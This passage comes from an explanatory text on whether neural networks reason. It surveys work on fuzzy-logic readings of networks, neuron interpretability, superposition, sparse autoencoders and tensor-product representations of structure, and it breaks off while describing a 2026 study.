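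Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, define both notions exactly for networks. They read a trained network as a set of weighted rules of the form "typical C's are D's". In one of their examples, the rules about typical employees give a weight of 100 to having a boss, −50 to being young and −70 to taking classes. A person's score is the sum of the weights that apply, much as a neuron sums its weighted inputs. Bob has a boss, is not young and takes no classes, so he scores 100. Tom takes classes, has no boss and is not young, so he scores −70 and is the less typical employee.

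In this framework, running the network on a set of inputs produces one interpretation, which assigns degrees to concepts for each input. A statement follows from the rules only if it is true in every interpretation that satisfies them, so it can be true in the network's interpretation without following from the rules. A separate program can check whether a statement is true in the network's interpretation. This is useful for finding out what a network does, but the checking program and its user, rather than the network, apply the logic.

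None of this proves that a network cannot derive conclusions. A computer chip only evaluates logical formulas, yet it can run a program that proves theorems. The program derives conclusions because patterns in the chip stand for premises and the rules for changing those patterns correspond to valid inferences. A network could do the same if its activations stood for statements. Whether it does depends on what the activations stand for and how they affect one another, and a formula with the same output does not settle that.

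It is hard to answer this question by reading the formula, because the formulas are very long. Heiman and colleagues translate a network with two inputs, three neurons and six weights. When its formula is written out in full, the inputs appear 128 times, because a weight of 8 means eight copies of everything that feeds into it. The number of copies multiplies from layer to layer. In a network with 100 inputs and ten layers of 100 neurons, even if every weight were 1, the inputs would appear $10^{20}$ times in the formula for a single neuron in the tenth layer. Naming each neuron's formula and referring to it by name avoids the repetition, but the result is the network's wiring diagram in another notation. Heiman and colleagues call it debatable whether fuzzy logic is easy enough for people to follow.

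Simplifying the formula is another option, and Godfrey and Gashler's experiment suggests what it can cost. They built networks from units that combine two inputs and have an adjustable setting. One setting makes the unit an "and", another a "neither", and a third a test for whether the inputs agree, with a continuous range in between. Training chose the settings. Afterwards, the researchers rounded the parameters to obtain clean logical expressions and measured the error of the networks and the expressions on five classification problems:

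| Problem | Ordinary network | Network of logical units | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.26% | 2.77% | 2.84% |
| Diabetes | 29.68% | 22.79% | 35.06% |
| Vehicle type | 18.01% | 28.71% | 67.84% |
| Waveform | 14.95% | 15.27% | 68.43% |
| Yeast proteins | 46.12% | 49.77% | 82.94% |

The readable version performed about as well as the network only on the breast cancer problem. On the others, rounding removed the intermediate settings that held much of what the network had learned. These networks were designed to be read as logic, so the same method is unlikely to work better on an ordinary network.

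### Logical cells in small trained networks

A more informative approach is to train a network in the usual way and check whether its neurons come to represent statements relevant to the answer. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud did this with small networks in *Logical Information Cells I* (2021). Their first task came from a model of neurons in the monkey brain. The input describes a pointing movement at some angle, and the network has to decide whether the eye, the hand or both made it. The researchers recorded how each hidden neuron responded to each of the three possibilities across all angles.

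Some neurons had a fixed activation for one or two of the possibilities, whatever the angle. For example, if a neuron always outputs the same value when the eye moves alone, we can deduce from any other value that the hand moved alone or both moved. With a second hidden layer, many more neurons behaved this way. Single neurons usually did not contain enough information to settle the answer, but groups of them did. Whenever the researchers could deduce an answer from the neurons' activations, it was correct.

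In the second task, the network had to classify coloured bars on a line as separate, overlapping or lying one inside the other. One hidden layer brought the error down to about 1 per cent. Adding a second and third layer did not reduce it further, but it changed how the network reached its answers. With two hidden layers, the network used something like Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. With three, a large population of neurons appeared whose activations took a few distinct values and ruled out particular answers. These networks also compared the lengths of the bars, although length was not part of any question. The comparison is a useful intermediate result because a long bar cannot lie inside a short one.

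Here, networks with nearly the same error differed in how closely their internals resembled logic, so their behaviour alone could not have shown which of them worked by elimination. The equivalence theorems do not capture this difference, because logic can at least approximate the functions that all of these networks compute.

It is less certain that the networks themselves made the deductions, because an observer can deduce things from a neuron's activation that the rest of the network never uses. To address this, Belfiore and colleagues took some groups of three neurons, made a table of which answers each neuron could rule out, and applied the network's outgoing weights to it. This gave the correct classification, which is good evidence that later layers use the neurons in the way the logic suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their findings depend partly on which statements they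 chose to look for. When they moved to a full description of three bars, the values became less distinct and the neurons behaved more like estimators of probability.

### Networks built from comparisons

Blazek and Lin (2020), in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning*, instead built each neuron as a fuzzy classifier with a known label. Their training method, which does not use gradual error correction, first sorts the examples of each class into subgroups, such as apples and pears within fruit. For pairs of subgroups from different classes, say apples and carrots, it then computes the flat boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Each boundary becomes a sigmoid neuron, which in this case measures whether an input is more like an apple or a carrot. The next layer combines these comparisons into neurons for apples, pears and carrots, and the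 last layer combines those into fruit and vegetables.

On handwritten digits, such a network made 2.73 per cent errors, compared with 1.62 per cent for an ordinary network of the same size. Its advantage appeared on problems that differed from the training examples. In one test, the training set consisted of 56 pictures, each with a single horizontal or vertical stripe across its full width or height. Both kinds of network then had to judge the orientation of shapes they had never seen:

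| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter lines | 7.3% errors | 0% |
| Diagonal lines | 31.7% errors | 0% |
| Outlines of boxes | 32.8% errors | 0% |

For this test, Blazek and Lin made the weights so large that the neurons output only 0, 1 or, in a tie, 0.5, which let them translate the whole network into a short program. They did the same with a network for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They trained this network only on cases with a single city left to visit, at zero distance. It then planned routes through ten cities exactly as well as the rule "always go to the nearest unvisited city". The ordinary network also scored perfectly in training, but its routes were longer.

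Applying a rule to much harder cases than the ones it came from is a good sign of reasoning in the behavioural sense, and here the steps can also be inspected. But the rules are very simple, and always going to the nearest city often misses the shortest route. The method also suits the stripe problem unusually well. Its first layer has 784 neurons (28 × 28), one for each pairing of a horizontal stripe with a vertical one, so much of the insight that orientation depends on comparing rows with columns came from the training method. The ordinary networks were small and were trained on only 56 pictures, so their failure is only weak evidence about large networks trained on vast amounts of data.

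Blazek and Lin also started ordinary training from the weights of their successful network, with some random noise added. Once the noise exceeded 1 per cent, the trained network no longer judged all the diagonal lines correctly. For the boxes, the limit was 3 per cent. An ordinary network of that size can therefore represent the general rule with one setting of its weights. But other settings fit the 56 training pictures equally well, and error correction led to those instead.

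## What neurons in trained networks respond to, and how layers build on them

Blazek and Lin knew what each of their neurons compared, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what a neuron responds to in a network trained in the ordinary way. Most of the work on single neurons was done between 2017 and 2023 and is now dated, because it used networks that are small by today's standards. Much of it used networks that classify photographs, because anyone can see what is in a photograph.

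### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested each neuron against 1,197 visual concepts. They collected pictures with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The networks were convolutional, so they applied the same neuron at every position in the picture. Each neuron produced a map of activations, high in some places and low in others.

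For each neuron, the researchers found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions. They kept the regions above this level and measured their overlap with the labelled regions. The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron's regions and the lamps in the pictures each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the score is 500/1,500, or 0.33. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

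That threshold is low, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each can reach it with only 77 pixels in common. But the score can also understate a good match. If a concept covers ten times as many pixels as the neuron's regions, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even when all the neuron's pixels show the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

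Human raters also looked at the image patches that activated a neuron most and judged whether a given phrase described them. In the last of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image network, the raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of 256 neurons. For these neurons, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they confirmed descriptions for only 57 of 96 neurons. They accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels there, partly because the collection had few names for the simple patterns that first-layer neurons respond to.

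In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, individual neurons were much more likely than arbitrary mixtures of them to match concepts that people have names for. Bau and colleagues tested this because, with so many concepts to choose from, any mixture might have matched one. They replaced the layer's 256 activations with 256 weighted sums of them that amounted to a rotation. A rotation loses no information, and a later layer could undo it exactly, so the network would have classified pictures equally well. The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts.

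The labels also changed from layer to layer. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while many more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. This fits the idea that later neurons classify the results of earlier ones. The detectors depended on the task too. A network trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than one trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a kitchen or a street is made up of many objects. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. Retraining can also change a neuron's class. On the project's website, MIT CSAIL shows a "dog" detector that became a "waterfall" detector when its network was retrained for a new problem.

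A good overlap score does not show that the network uses the neuron, but switching it off is a simple way to check. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* reports that removing a "snow" neuron from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. That is a large effect for one neuron, though the network evidently had other ways of recognising most ski resorts.

### From wheels and windows to a car

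In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between neurons as well as the neurons' responses. They studied InceptionV1, an image network trained to distinguish many kinds of objects and animals, including about a hundred breeds of dog. A neuron in such a network has a separate weight for each earlier feature at each position in a small grid, for example five by five. Its weights can therefore specify both which features should be present and where.

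A curve detector, for example, responds to a curve in one orientation. It has positive weights for simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights for those of the opposite orientation. A car detector in a later layer counts windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom as evidence of a car.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 3 for windows at the top, a weight of 3 for wheels at the bottom, weights of 0 for everything else, and a bias of −4. With ReLU, it outputs 2 for a car that shows both features fully, and 0 for a house with windows, a bicycle, or a car lying on its roof. This is the soft "and" again, now applied to features at particular positions. A neuron can thus register one spatial relation, windows above wheels, but only for this pair of features. That is much less than the general ability to recognize relations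 that Rosenblatt's perceptron lacked.

The same network also has a circuit that resembles exclusive-or. It detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate paths, and each path inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this arrangement, because a neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler.

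Negative weights are harder to study than positive ones because the usual method is to look for pictures that activate a neuron strongly, and these mostly show the evidence in favour. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out that ReLU makes the problem worse, because a neuron that detects dogs outputs 0 both for a picture with strong evidence against a dog and for a picture with no evidence at all.

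The team checked its account by changing the network. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks, after which the network misclassified animals facing right. The team also wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training, and produced curve detectors much like those the network had learned. This is better evidence than overlap because it shows that the team's description was complete enough to build the detectors from. But Olah estimated that the team understood only about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with far better coverage in the early layers.

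The car detector also shows why the remaining neurons were so difficult to interpret. In the next layer, the network has no dedicated car detector and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. A dog neuron that receives some of the car feature responds to both dogs and cars. This saves a neuron, and later layers can still tell the two apart as long as dogs and cars seldom appear together. The previous layer had a clean car detector, so the mixing cannot be due to an inability to separate cars from dogs.

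Neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated properties are called polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as much as possible. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing intermediate between cats and cars. The neuron is still a fuzzy classifier, for the class "cat face or car front or cat leg". But its activation is much less useful as a membership degree, because a high value could mean a clear cat or a clear car, and a middling value could mean a poor example of either. Connections are also harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between those meanings.

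### Describing neurons with logical formulas

A neuron sometimes looks like a poor detector because its label is too narrow. This happens when researchers may use only one concept per neuron and the neuron responds to a broader class. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore described neurons with formulas that combine concepts using "and", "or" and "not". Their program starts with single concepts, adds one more to each of the ten best formulas, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. It scores formulas by overlap, as Network Dissection does.

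One neuron in their image network had the label "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best formula with three concepts scored 0.12, and the best with ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and excludes football fields. The neuron detects sports grounds, and "bullring" was the single concept that fit best. Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average score rose 68 per cent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

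Some of this gain is automatic. The program can always keep the shorter formula, so allowing longer ones can hardly lower the best score, and a long enough list joined by "or" will cover many accidental responses. So Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. Most of the meaningful neurons had formulas that were easy to recognise as a class, such as towers or bathrooms. Others had odd formulas but made sense in pictures. For instance, the neuron described as "cradle or bus or fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the collection had no label. A few responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

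An average overlap of 0.099 still leaves most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the search does not guarantee the best formula, so it may have missed better ones. More basically, the search looks only at a neuron's highest activations and treats them as simply "on". La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that such formulas cover a small part of the activation range, and they look for separate formulas for several parts of it. This matters for the fuzzy reading because, if a neuron measures how far something is a sports ground, its middling activations should go with doubtful sports grounds, and a method that looks only at the top 0.5 per cent of activations cannot show whether they do.

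Mu and Andreas also examined a network trained on a task that looks like reasoning. Given two sentences, it had to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Many neurons followed simple word cues. One responded when the second sentence mentioned sitting, sleeping or eating, and counted towards "contradiction" because such words often occurred in contradictory pairs in the training data. Another responded when the two sentences shared most of their words, and counted towards "implies". In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher when a more easily described neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31), but in this network it tended to be lower (−0.60).

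So a neuron with a clear meaning is not necessarily a sign of good reasoning. These neurons were fuzzy classifiers with recognisable classes, but the classes were wrong for the task. Mu and Andreas could change the network's answers in predictable ways by inserting chosen words. The network was small and predates current language models, and the finding can't be assumed to hold for them without new evidence.

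### Automatic explanations of a language model's neurons

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used another language model, GPT-4, to do it. They gave GPT-4 short texts with a neuron's activation for each token and had it write a brief description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the description alone. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description has no predictive value.

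They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of high-scoring descriptions at about 1,700, roughly half a per cent of all neurons.

The share of neurons with a simple description may be higher than half a per cent. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and its descriptions improved when it considered counterexamples and revised them, so it may have missed simple descriptions of some neurons. Others might respond to a single property for which people have no word. But the high scores overstated how well the descriptions fitted. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to 64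 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the phrases they responded to fitted the descriptions. One neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself".

The original scores missed such errors because each used only ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random texts, which is very unlikely.

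Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used these neurons. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could give the network a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value for another year. If the neuron carried the year, the network's answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect in the neurons they tested, so even a correct description of what one of them responds to would not have identified a step in the calculation.

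Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar descriptions to predict whether a phrase fitted the description. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a single neuron. But 16 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so a lot of information about each concept was evidently spread over neurons with unrelated descriptions.

### Three features in two numbers

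Superposition would explain this spread. It is possible because a property can correspond to a direction (a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons) rather than to a single neuron, and there is room for more directions than neurons.

The smallest example stores three features in two numbers. The two numbers may be negative, as they can be in the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Think of them as a point on a flat surface, and give the features three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

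$$\text{cat} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{tree} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When several features are present, the network adds their arrows. A ReLU neuron in the next layer reads out a feature by using that feature's arrow as its weights. When only a cat is present, the cat neuron's total is $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$. The car neuron's total is $-0.5$, which ReLU turns into 0, and the tree neuron also outputs 0.

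| Present | The two numbers | Cat neuron | Car neuron | Tree neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as only one feature is present, the network can recover all three perfectly from two numbers. With two features present, each appears at half strength, so a perfectly clear cat gets a degree of 0.5 because there is a car beside it. With all three, the arrows cancel and nothing remains. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely present together. (A sum also keeps no record of how its features belong together, which matters for sentences about who did what to whom.)

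In this example, both numbers are polysemantic. The first is high for cats and low for both cars and trees, and the second is high for cars and low for trees. Someone who studied each number alone would find no neat classes, although the network easily handles three.

More dimensions make the arrangement much more efficient. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, compared with 0.5 for the three arrows. The errors still add up when many features are present at once, but ReLU and a suitable threshold can remove many of the small ones.

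### Recovering the directions

If a network stores its features in this way, researchers need to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. Their main tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that they train on the large network's activations. Its one hidden layer has many more units than its input has numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses one of typical size, with 73,728 hidden units for the 2,304 numbers that one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B outputs for each token.

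In the basic version, each hidden unit is a ReLU neuron with the 2,304 numbers as its inputs. Each unit $j$ also has a direction $d_j$ of its own. The autoencoder multiplies this direction by the unit's activation $z_j$, does the same for all the others, and adds up the results to get a copy $\hat{x}$ of the original list $x$. Training reduces

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original, and the second penalises activation. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because of this penalty, the autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few units, usually between 80 and 320 in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues.

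The penalty matters because the three arrows cancel when added, so the same point can be described in more than one way. A cat can be written as "cat 1, car 0, tree 0" or as "cat 1.5, car 0.5, tree 0.5", and both give the point (1, 0). The activations add up to 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. If the network's real features are also rare, as the method assumes, the shortest description is likely to be the right one.

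Some versions use a sharper cut-off than ReLU. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the JumpReLU unit, which outputs zero if its input is below a learned threshold and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. This removes weak responses caused by small overlaps with other features without shrinking strong responses.

In 2023, researchers used the method to find units in small language models that responded to fairly specific things, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology. By the end of 2024, they had applied it to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the units behaved more like single-concept classifiers than the neurons did.

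### What sparse autoencoders may be missing

Criticisms of autoencoders accumulated in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues list studies in which autoencoders gave different results after small changes to their settings or starting weights, generalised poorly to other data, and performed badly in practical applications. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, add that supervised methods, which learn a concept from labelled examples, often do better than autoencoders. This counts against the claim that autoencoders find the network's own concepts, since a clean detector for a concept should help considerably in recognising it.

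The penalty causes another known fault, called absorption. Suppose one unit responds to birds and another to penguins. For a penguin, activating both units incurs a larger penalty than activating one, so training may make the penguin unit represent "bird" as well and leave the bird unit inactive. The bird unit then looks like a bird detector but unpredictably fails to respond to some birds.

We can't easily tell how serious such faults are, because nobody has a list of a real network's features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data whose features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, some to be used often and others rarely, and added up about 20 at a time. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder on the sums. All four reproduced the data fairly well, capturing about 71 per cent of the variation. But three recovered only 7 to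 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of active units for each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9 per cent, while another found 3 of the 3,200.

So the directions can be recovered in principle, at least in an easy case, but an autoencoder that accurately reconstructs its inputs has not necessarily recovered them. Real features are probably not random directions, and structure among them could make recovering them easier or harder.

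For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that could learn much less. In one version the directions $d_j$ stayed at their random starting values, in another the incoming weights did, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance from where they started. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has discovered the network's features, these versions should have failed them. They came close to the normal ones:

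| Test | Restricted versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the copy | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising concepts with a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version restricts the autoencoder less than it may seem to. Its directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction can still have an overlap of about 0.6 with any feature it needs to represent, far more than chance would give. The other two versions left half of the weights free to train. The results therefore show that high scores on these tests, including those for how easily units can be described, are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the classes the network uses, though they don't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

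An autoencoder's copy also differs from the original list of numbers, and no unit describes this error. Researchers who study a model through an autoencoder usually add the error back in, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does, so that the model still gives the same outputs. Part of the calculation then uses numbers that have no label.

Some properties, such as the orientation of a curve, don't fit a single direction. A single number couldn't keep rising as the curve turned and also return to its starting value after a full turn. InceptionV1 instead uses a family of curve detectors, and as a curve turns, one detector's response gradually fades while the next begins to respond. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models similarly place the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. An autoencoder can assign a unit to each part of such a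 circle, and each unit is then a reasonable fuzzy classifier, for example of "roughly Monday", but none of them represents the fact that the days form a cycle.

### Neuron, direction or neither

Given these problems, Arora and colleagues went back to neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because researchers had usually measured the output of a feed-forward layer, after the outgoing weights had mixed the neurons' activations. ReLU and similar functions act on each neuron separately, so one would expect to find meaningful units in the activations before this mixing. This may also be why the rotation in Network Dissection destroyed so many detectors.

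Their test used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do". They looked for a small set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for this choice. To test a set, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also averaged only the neurons in the set, which should remove the preference. Measuring the activations instead of the mixed outputs made the sets about a hundred times smaller. When they also used a better method of choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, no more than the number of autoencoder units needed. Using neurons also avoids the error an autoencoder makes when it copies the activations, because the neurons are part of the model.

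This is a strong result about which parts of the network perform the task, but it doesn't show that each neuron classifies a single concept. One of the 200 neurons that matter for verbs can also respond to French recipes, and the test would not reveal this because it contains no recipes. A network can therefore use a small circuit for one task and still have a great deal of superposition across all tasks.

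The choice between neurons and directions is also less stark than the debate makes it seem, because a neuron's incoming weights define a direction in the layer before it. In the example with the three arrows, the cat feature is a direction across two polysemantic numbers, but the network classifies by that feature only when a neuron in the next layer, with weights along that direction, turns it into a degree. Similarly, a later neuron in InceptionV1 can recover "car" from a pattern across dog detectors.

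A neuron is a fuzzy classifier in the mathematical sense, whatever it responds to. In the early layers of image networks, single neurons fairly often respond to classes that people would recognise. Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that this is much less common in language models, where directions in activation space are better candidates. However, some properties need several dimensions, and the best current method for finding directions can pass its tests without finding the right ones. "Each neuron detects a concept" is therefore a useful first approximation, but it is wrong for many real neurons.

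This doesn't necessarily count against reasoning in the process sense. An intermediate result can stand for a premise even if it is spread over hundreds of neurons, just as a computer stores a number across many switches.

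## Whether networks can represent who did what to whom

Most premises state how things are related, and a list of detected features leaves that out. Suppose a network represents each word by two numbers and a sentence by their sum:

$$\text{cats} = (1,\ 2), \qquad \text{chase} = (0,\ 2), \qquad \text{dogs} = (3,\ 1).$$

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both come out as (4, 5), because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Every later layer receives the same two numbers for both sentences, so no amount of training could make those layers treat the sentences differently. The same would happen with 7 − 4 and 4 − 7, and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". A network has to link each element to its position as well as detect it, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

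An obvious fix is to have a separate feature for each word in each position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The two sentences then have different sums.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn considered and rejected this repair in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network and doesn't operate on structured symbols.

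They compared two imaginary machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape and has a single rule: whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" is on the tape, write P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", so the machine only has to copy out a part. The same rule works for "C and D", and for long formulas joined by "and". The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". Although the first node's label has parts, the node itself has none, and the network would run in the same way with different labels. To infer C from "C and D", the network needs separate nodes and a separate connection.

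Such a network could make one inference and be unable to make another of the same form. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought never has such gaps. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and explained it by proposing that thoughts are mental symbols made of parts. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one can also form the other.

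Features such as "John as subject" don't explain this, because "John as subject" and "John as object" have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels. They also fail for longer sentences. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both have John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, and loving and hating, so these features can't distinguish them. More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", could, but then there would have to be nearly as many features as sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

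They didn't deny that networks can handle symbols. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and therefore any symbol system. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. Either connectionism cannot explain systematicity, in which case it is inadequate as a theory of thought, or it explains systematicity by implementing a system of mental symbols, in which case it is not an alternative to such symbols.

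This dilemma is a problem for connectionism as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for whether networks can reason. A network without structured representations could not represent most premises, but one that merely implements a symbol system could.

### Smolensky's tensor products

In *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, Smolensky (1987) had already described a way to build structure into activations without a separate feature for every combination. He treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with a position, called a role. Each filler and each role has its own vector, or list of numbers. He binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called the tensor product, written ⊗. The sum of the grids for all the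 pairs represents the whole structure.

Take the vectors for cats and dogs from above, and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The verb would have a role of its own, but the example works without it. "Cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{dogs}\otimes\text{object} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

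and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\text{dogs}\otimes\text{subject} + \text{cats}\otimes\text{object} = \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences now have different representations, although both use the same four vectors. No single number in the grid stands for "cats" or "subject".

Unbinding recovers a filler from the grid. To find the subject, one multiplies each row's numbers by the matching numbers in the subject vector, adds the results and divides by 2, the sum of the squares of the numbers in that vector. For "cats chase dogs", the top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), which is cats. With the object vector, the rows give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the object is (3, 1), which is dogs.

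The other filler drops out each time because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they weren't, unbinding would need a slightly different vector, but it would still be exact as long as no role vector was a weighted sum of the others. With more roles than dimensions, the fillers interfere, as the three features did when they shared two numbers.

Ordinary neurons can do the unbinding because it requires only a weighted sum with fixed weights. Binding is harder because it requires multiplying two activations. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky used units that each multiply one feature of the role by one feature of the filler. If these features are degrees between 0 and 1, each unit computes the product version of the fuzzy "and".

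This answers the objection to "John as subject", because John has the same vector in every role. Representing 300 nouns in 12 positions therefore takes only 312 vectors instead of 3,600. A whole structure can also be a filler, and *Tensor Product Representations of Subregular Formal Languages* (2019) explains this for linguists' tree diagrams. "John loves Mary" can then fill the first-clause role and "Bill hates Sally" the second-clause role, which keeps who loves whom separate from who hates whom.

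*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported that, after much debate, it was still uncertain whether Smolensky's model, or any of several others, explained systematicity without merely implementing a symbol system. Smolensky's representations were a proposal for how someone might design a network. In 1990 he suggested that networks might one day learn them unaided, but he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak.

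### An equation in place of the activations

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks now do this. Smolensky is one of the four authors. The method goes back to *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which applied it to recurrent networks, an older type that reads a text one item at a time. The researchers choose a set of fillers and roles that a network might represent, and then fit the equation

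$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to the network's activations. The $f$s and $r$s are the filler and role vectors, while $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the grid into a list of the right length. Fitting adjusts all of these numbers to bring the results as close as possible to the real activations. The researchers then replace the activations with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers on inputs they did not use for fitting.

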